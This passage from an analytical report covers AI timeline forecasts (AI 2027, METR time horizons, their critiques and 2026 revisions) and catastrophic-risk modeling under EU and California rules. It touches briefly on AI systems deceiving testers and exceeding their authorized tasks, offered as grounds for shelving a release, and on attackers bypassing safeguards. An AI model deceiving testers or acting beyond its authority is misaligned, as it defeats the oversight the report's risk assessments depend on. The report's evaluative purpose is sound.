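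Alexander finds that progress since 2020 has mostly followed measurable trends, without the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected. So the method has held up better than Yudkowsky predicted, although he was right to expect AI sooner than Cotra did. Alexander is not a neutral judge, since he helped write the next forecast.

### The AI 2027 timeline model

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues describe month by month how AI might automate coding in early 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. They later added a note that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland says in an AXRP interview (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing.

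A supplement estimates when AI companies will have a "superhuman coder", which does an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of its two methods uses measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. An AI system's 80% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the system completes 80% of the time. The timeline model starts in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, and another forecaster thought six weeks would be enough.

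In about 40% of the simulations, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, points out that the horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. From 15 minutes, it reaches ten working years in about 37 months. From 15 *nanoseconds*, it does so in about 45. An AI system 60 billion times less capable by this measure would delay the superhuman coder by only eight months.

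The forecasters argued that going from week-long to year-long tasks might require fewer new skills than going from hour-long to week-long tasks. titotal doubts this, because AI systems learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects. He also objects to the equation the simulations use to represent AI speeding up AI research. When run backwards in time, it implies that progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%.

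METR's data had only 11 points, and many curves fit them if one has a reason to discount some. titotal drew six such curves without endorsing any. The table shows when each curve reaches the two forecasters' thresholds.

| Assumption about the trend | Six-week horizon | Ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
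| The faster growth of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| The average growth since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth soon levels off | Never | Never |

If a superhuman coder counts as advanced AI, a funder using the ten-year threshold in mid-2025 should have picked the fast project under the first three curves and the slow one under the others, but the data were not enough to decide between the two projects.

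Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland accepted several corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty. He agreed that a graph the team had shared did not represent the timeline model's typical results. But he maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and that a forecast has to include important factors even when no data exist for them. He called the model the "least bad" available. That is a good reason to publish it, but it may still be inadequate for choosing between the two projects.

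### The successor and its revisions

The team replaced this with the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents an alternative with eight, and criticizes the larger model for depending too heavily on whether doublings get easier, since that parameter alone can move the date of an "automated coder" from 2028 to 2049. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

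AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New AI systems had done better than the two forecasters expected, and both shortened their estimates of the doubling time.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already doubled engineers' speed, that the speedup minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The speedup minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

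If AI makes engineers only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treats as a lower bound, the calculated wait rises to 44 months, still under the five-year line. With his starting value, the wait would exceed five years only if the doubling time were longer than about 14 months, nearly three times his estimate. For a funder who counts an automated coder as advanced AI, the fast project is therefore the better choice under a wide range of inputs.

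Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views.

The latest revision came on November 10, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from these figures that AI's contribution is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers. They published quickly and warned that the update might contain errors. METR's range for the overall speedup was also wide, from 1.3 to 3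 times, and at the low end AI's contribution would be a speedup of about 1.2 times instead of 1.7.

At the start of 2026, Lifland's median forecast for an automated coder was six years away, which favored the slow project. By November, he expected the more demanding milestone within about a year, which favored the fast one. A funder who followed his forecasts would have switched projects before the slow one had produced anything.

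These forecasts are now conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down, but a funder has to allow for a slowdown. Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is more than five years away without a slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that would certainly delay it past that point. The overall chance that it is more than five years away is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44%, so the slow project is slightly better after all.

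### The record up to December 2026

Forecasters who reviewed their own predictions in 2026 mostly found that they had underestimated AI progress. In November, Lifland and colleagues called the current speedup from AI very unexpected. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The record was then about five hours. A new AI system soon reached about 12 hours, although the uncertainty ranged from 5 to 66 hours. By early March, Cotra judged that her forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

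Some recent errors were overestimates. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen good arguments that AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Progress turned out to be only somewhat faster than in 2024, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days instead of every 185.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their team's *AI 2027* scenario, and the August update put it at 70–90%. The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving about 23 months after publication. Progress would have to run at less than about 38% of the scenario's pace to push that date more than five years past publication. The date stays within five years at either 65% or 90%, so the difference doesn't matter to a funder who chose between the two projects in April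 2025.

### Errors of date and errors of direction

Most of these forecasters correctly predicted how AI would change but misjudged when. Cotra correctly expected that more computation and better algorithms would keep improving AI, but her date now looks about twenty years too late. *AI 2027* described the automation of coding well but was somewhat early. Such errors affect the choice between two projects only if they move the forecast past the date at which the better project changes, as Cotra's did.

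A forecast that is wrong about what will happen can make preparations useless, whatever date it gives. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects and prioritize acquiring computing power. The August update finds no sign of either. The scenario also predicted that the leading American company would by then be secure against major criminal groups and insiders, but the forecasters judge that OpenAI and Anthropic are not. A government that had planned for one centralized Chinese project would have prepared for the wrong situation, and moving the forecast back a year might not help. Moravec's forecast was wrong in a similar way, because the hardware he predicted did not bring human-level AI.

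Recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to consider earlier dates, but these misses are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. Cotra's January forecast and the first version of the AI Futures Model both relied on METR's time horizons, so the same surge in coding ability made both look too cautious. Good forecasts of AI progress can help a funder choose between fast and slow projects, but the persuasion tournament provides no evidence that the people who make them are also better at judging the risk of catastrophe.

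### Whether the date should change the plan

titotal concludes that people should look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI. This advice is easiest to follow if most good preparations are the same under any date. The fast project fits that description, since it always pays 4 units, but it is the better choice only when the chance of a long wait is below 40%. If a third project paid 10 units under any date, the funder could choose it without a forecast. The claim is therefore about which projects exist. Requiring companies to report serious incidents may be useful under any date, but training a generation of specialists is not much use if AI arrives next year.

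*The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, argues that in AI governance short and long timelines call for different plans. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go into state policy or work with the current administration, while someone who expects it in 30 years might build expertise first. A plan that tries to cover both cases could work badly in either. If so, even rough evidence about when AGI will arrive and how well each plan would work can change which plan is best.

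A funder who puts 60% of the money into the slow project and 40% into the fast one limits the largest regret to 2.4 units, compared with 4 for funding only the slow project and 6 for funding only the fast one. But if payoffs rise in proportion to spending, splitting the money never has a higher expected value than funding only the better project. Splitting can raise the expected value if each project's first dollars do the most good, but according to the reply, both kinds of governance work are too neglected for returns to have fallen much. A career is also harder to divide than a budget.

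The reply accepts that people can lose credibility by acting on a short timeline that turns out to be wrong. Suppose the fast project loses 2 units this way if AI is more than five years away. The slow project is then better if 10 × p exceeds 4 − 2 × p, which lowers the break-even value of p from 40% to 33%. In August, Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which implies a 20% to 40% chance of waiting more than five years. For a funder using those figures, the choice of project could have depended on whether the loss of credibility was counted.

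## Risk models in AI regulation and company decisions

A company with a new AI system has to decide whether to release it, add safeguards or wait. Rules in Europe and California now require developers of the most advanced systems to assess catastrophic risks, but don't specify how much a risk model's estimate should influence that decision.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. Signing it is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting say they assumed these duties would cover only 5 to 15 companies.

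A company that signs agrees to write scenarios for each large-scale risk, build a risk model from them with methods that are at least "state of the art", and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. It then applies acceptance criteria it set in advance, with a safety margin. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company has to make it acceptable before going ahead, for example by adding safeguards or restricting access, and then assess it again.

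The Code accepts a label such as "moderate" or "critical" as a risk estimate, so companies don't have to give a number. An official considering a safeguard with a break-even probability of 4% can't use "moderate" unless the company also gives the range of probabilities it covers. For the main risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, the acceptance criteria must refer to what the AI system can do. Adding risk estimates to these criteria is optional, so a company can follow the Code without comparing a modeled probability with a limit.

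The company also chooses the size of the safety margin, which has to allow for abilities the tests may have missed, how accurate similar assessments have been, and people getting around the safeguards. A company that thinks its estimates could be too low by a factor of four would need an estimate below 1% to be confident that the risk was below 4%.

Signatories must also forecast when they will have a system that exceeds the highest risk tier their systems have already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, so forecasts like those in the previous section now have a regulatory use.

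The grace period for enforcing these duties ended on August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring AI systems released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. According to Jackson and colleagues, it requires developers to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to publish their assessments and safeguards. A catastrophic risk is one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The law sets a size of harm but no probability, so if two companies assessed the risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack, one could accept a 1% chance per year and the other only 0.01%.

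### From test scores to expected damage

One of the most detailed methods for producing a number comes from SaferAI, a research organization. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe it in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Modelers combine types of attacker, target and attack. For cyberattacks this gives 560 combinations, and they keep a small number that are plausible, common in the past or likely to change most because of AI.
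2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Modelers divide the chance of success further, into the steps of the attack.
3. Estimate each quantity for attackers who don't use AI, mainly from incident records and past cases. This is the baseline.
4. Choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI systems, and rank the tasks by difficulty.
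5. Ask experts what each quantity would be if a given task were the hardest that an AI system could reliably solve. They answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges many times, and combine them to get a distribution of annual damage.

Suppose 100 groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups and the number of attempts per group by 20% each, the chance of success to 3%, and the damage per successful attack by 10%, the expected damage more than doubles, to about $47.5 million, even though none of the four quantities doubles.

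Dividing an attack into more steps makes each step easier to match to a test. But the modelers must then specify how the attack happens, and they may leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a single overall estimate. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing when good data exist for a whole stage.

They also ran a simple check on the third step. They secretly falsified three of 12 baseline probabilities, along with the reasons given for those three, and asked a cybersecurity expert to review all 12. The expert objected to all three false ones. A test of one reviewer isn't much evidence, but an official could easily require the same check of any company that relies on expert review.

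In the sixth step, each simulation takes all its values from one expert. This avoids the problem in Bates's survey, where mixing different people's answers lowered the average risk.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine risk models with this method, for attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. They used two benchmarks, and the leading AI systems of October 2025 had solved 55% of the tasks in one and 12.5% in the other.

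In seven of the nine scenarios, access to AI at that level raised expected annual damage above the baseline. The estimates were significantly higher still for an AI system that could solve all the benchmark tasks. The increases came mainly from the number of attackers in some scenarios, and from the chance of success or the damage per attack in others.

Human experts supplied the estimates of AI's effect for only one scenario, an attack on small and medium-sized businesses. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. For the other scenarios the team used an AI system that played five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

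In the scenario that both groups estimated, the AI system's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Such gaps multiply, so if three quantities are each half as large, the total is an eighth as large. In some comparisons, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the AI system's, and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

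In two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce expected damage. One reason the AI system gave was that the AI tools of the time might mislead or slow skilled attackers. But it also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average. Suppose the baseline is a 90% chance of $1 million in damage and a 10% chance of $21 million, for an average of $3 million. If an estimator raises the typical damage to $1.5 million but leaves out the rare large loss, the average falls by half. An official who saw only the final figures could conclude that AI had made such attacks less dangerous.

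The team made several other simplifications, and each probably pushes the estimates in a known direction.

| Simplification | Likely effect on estimated damage |
|---|---|
| The nine scenarios cover only some kinds of attack | Too low |
| The team doesn't model extreme losses separately | Too low |
| The number of attackers doesn't rise when success becomes more likely | Too low |
| Defenders don't improve their defenses in response to AI | Too high |
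| Attackers get around all the AI company's safeguards | Too high |

To illustrate the third simplification, suppose AI leads to either 100 attackers with a 1% chance of success each or 300 attackers with a 3% chance each, and the two cases are equally likely. The expected number of successes is 5, but multiplying the average number of attackers, 200, by the average chance, 2%, gives only 4.

Some errors in the table overstate cyber risk and others understate it, so the total isn't a reliable lower bound, even though it leaves out many kinds of attack. Hodges's a fortiori argument works only if the errors are all in the same direction. Murray and colleagues defend the last two assumptions by arguing that attackers adopt AI faster than defenders and can still bypass safeguards. Those two errors are small if both conditions continue to hold, but someone has to keep checking that they do.

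Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions without further validation, but think the results can help set priorities. Setting priorities this way is reasonable unless an error affects some options more than others, which the missing large losses could do.

The method does make it easy to update an estimate. When a new AI system comes out, an analyst can enter its benchmark scores without questioning the experts again. But once AI systems solve every task in the benchmark, a much stronger system gets the same score, and therefore the same estimated risk, as the one before it.

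### A network for judging whether a threshold has been crossed

Companies' own safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the cyber thresholds that AI companies had published. Most stated no probabilities and used words such as "meaningful" or "significant", which a company can interpret as it likes. A few were more exact. The AI company Magic set a threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks, and an early OpenAI framework referred to a doubling of attackers' productivity, though OpenAI later removed that reference.

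Many frameworks also compare a new AI system with existing AI systems instead of with a world without AI. If each release is 20% riskier than the last, every comparison shows a modest increase, but after five releases the risk is about two and a half times its original level.

Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network to judge whether risk has reached an intolerable level. Modelers break a threshold into factors they can estimate, such as attackers' skill, the AI system's abilities and the state of defenses. They link these factors in the network so that new evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others.

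A modeler can enter expert opinion into the network as if it were a small set of past cases. If an expert puts the chance of success at 10% and the modeler gives this opinion the weight of 20 attempts, it counts as two successes in 20. Ten real attempts with five successes would then raise the estimate to seven in 30, or 23%.

A small network shows how this could inform a decision. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new AI system can carry out a major cyberattack. If it can, the chance of a 100-unit loss is 40% when defenders are unprepared and 10% when they are prepared, and the official thinks defenders are equally likely to be prepared or unprepared. If it can't, the chance of that loss is 1%. A test flags 90% of systems that have the ability and 20% of those that don't.

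| What the official knows | Chance that the system has the ability | Chance of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No test result | 20% | 5.8% |
| The test flags the system | 53% | 13.7% |
| The test flags the system, but defenders are prepared | 53% | 5.8% |
| The test does not flag the system | 3% | 1.7% |

If the official can buy the safeguard that costs 2 units and halves the risk, the break-even probability is 4%. If no test is available, the official should buy the safeguard. A test is worth about 0.75 units because the official can skip the safeguard if the test doesn't flag the system.

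This result depends on how well the test works. Jackson and colleagues point out that tests usually show only a lower bound on what an AI system can do. If this test flags only half of the systems that have the ability, the chance of the loss is 4.2% when the test doesn't flag a system. The official should then buy the safeguard whatever the test shows, so the test has no value for this decision.

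A network can also represent correlated steps. The cyberattack in the first section had four steps that each succeeded half the time, so the whole attack would succeed 6% of the time if the steps were independent. A modeler could add an underlying ability that the AI system has a 50% chance of having, and suppose that each step succeeds 90% of the time with it and 10% without it. Each step still succeeds half the time on average, but the whole attack now succeeds 33% of the time. The modeler only has to specify one shared cause instead of a separate correlation for each of the six pairs of steps.

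Murray and colleagues deal with correlation between steps mainly by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one did. This is simpler, but it relies on experts really imagining that the previous step succeeded, which Carlsmith feared people fail to do.

In a network, the modeler must specify 1,024 probabilities for a factor with ten yes-or-no causes, unless they simplify the relationship. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. Someone still has to decide what level of risk is intolerable, which Jackson and colleagues call a societal question rather than a statistical one.

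Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues offer a less precise alternative in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which builds on the tradition of the Reactor Safety Study. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace how each could lead to harm, and place the likelihood and severity of that harm in broad bands. Broad bands are enough for some decisions. An official with a 4% break-even probability could act on a band of 0.1% to 1%, but not on a band of 1% to 10%, because the true probability could then be on either side of 4%.

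### Ranking safeguards and certifying safety

Jackson and colleagues report on a 2026 workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. The participants were beginning to agree that the field will need many risk models, partly because different questions call for different ones. A risk model used to judge whether expected damage exceeds $1 billion has to be most accurate near that limit, but it doesn't need to describe every step of an attack. If the goal is to compare two safeguards, the model has to include the steps they act on, but it can be useful even if its total is wrong.

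As the first section explained, agreement between models on which measure works best can matter more for a decision than an accurate total. But the epidemic study showed that shared assumptions can produce such agreement, so officials should look for risk models that differ in structure as well as inputs. When weather forecasters combine models, they give more weight to those that have predicted well, but AI risk modelers have no record of catastrophes from which to calculate such weights.

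Workshop participants also suggested that many current methods may give only lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm. Suppose a regulator will tolerate $1 billion of expected damage a year, and a company's scenarios add up to $400 million. The total is $800 million if those scenarios cover half of the risk, which is within the limit, but $1.6 billion if they cover only a quarter. To certify that its system is within the limit, the company would have to show that its scenarios cover at least 40% of the risk.

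If the scenarios add up to $1.2 billion, though, the system is over the limit whatever the company left out, provided the included estimates aren't too high. A lower bound is therefore enough to show that a system is too dangerous, or to rank safeguards that act on the included scenarios, but not to certify that a system is safe.

To get an upper bound on risk, modelers have to use cautious values and allow for routes to harm that nobody has listed. Choosing those values is partly a matter of judgment, and a company that wants to release its system has a reason to choose favorable ones. Workshop participants agreed that an organization that provides services to a developer should not later audit that developer.

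Nobody can check either kind of bound against past AI catastrophes, but researchers can test parts of a risk model. In an uplift study, for example, they compare how well people with and without an AI system perform a task, then check whether the difference matches the experts' estimate. Modelers can also record the evidence behind each assumption and review it when a new attack or a much stronger AI system appears, instead of waiting for an annual update.

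Some predictions are testable too. Murray and colleagues say that if a risk model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and real damage didn't increase, that would be significant evidence against the model. Such comparisons will be difficult because incident reports often don't record whether an attacker used AI, and as more attackers adopt it, there will be fewer attacks without AI to provide a baseline.

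AI systems used in place of human experts are cheap enough to estimate thousands of values, but they are the same kind of technology whose risk is being assessed, and their estimates could share its biases. A modeler should at least compare some of their answers with those of human experts, as the cyber study did.

### Estimates as advice and as binding limits

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that risk estimates should inform companies' decisions without determining them. A company should first decide how much risk is too much, because risk is what people ultimately care about. It should then use that limit to help set capability thresholds and base its decisions mainly on those, because it can measure capabilities more reliably than it can estimate risk.

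For example, with a risk limit of 4%, the company can use the small network above to calculate that an AI system needs extra safeguards if the chance that it has the dangerous ability exceeds 12.5%. Testers can then concentrate on the ability, without estimating the risk of catastrophe again for each release.

However, the calculation needs updating. If all defenders turn out to be unprepared, the threshold falls to about 7.7%. A company that kept using 12.5% would accept more risk than it intended, even if its tests worked perfectly.

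A company can also base a release decision on how a system behaves in tests. For example, it might shelve a release because the system deceived testers and went beyond its authorized tasks more often than company standards allow. The company can apply those standards without knowing how likely such behavior is to cause a catastrophe, so the decision is easier to explain and harder to dispute than one based on a modeled probability.

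Any such standard still includes a judgment about how much misbehavior is too dangerous. If one system deceived people less often than another but exceeded its authority more often, the test results alone wouldn't show which was safer. A risk model that connected each behavior to possible harm could help compare them, even if it estimated total risk poorly.

A company can't explain away binding limits when a release is about to make money. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible system, in which regulators would require developers to model the risks, independent experts would audit the work, and the regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance before allowing a release. Aviation already has such limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent continued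 safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

Aircraft engineers can test components and study a long record of failures, which makes such a limit meaningful. The estimates of AI risk are much less stable. If human experts put the expected damage at $3 billion and an AI system simulating experts puts it at $300 million, a $1 billion limit would make the release depend on which estimate the company used. Touzet and colleagues don't want regulation to rest on probabilities alone. They note that all five industries they studied combine probabilistic assessments with firm guarantees against unacceptable events, and they call for research into AI systems that could provide such guarantees.

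A regulator could reduce the problem by making a limit binding in only one direction. An estimate above the limit would require the company to add safeguards or undergo an outside review, but an estimate below it would not be enough to approve the release. This suits lower bounds, which can show that a risk is too high but not that it is acceptably low, and a false alarm would do far less harm than wrongly cancelling a system. But the rule would also give companies a reason to model as few scenarios as possible, since each omitted scenario would lower the total. The regulator would therefore have to specify a minimum set of scenarios and require an independent check of the estimates.
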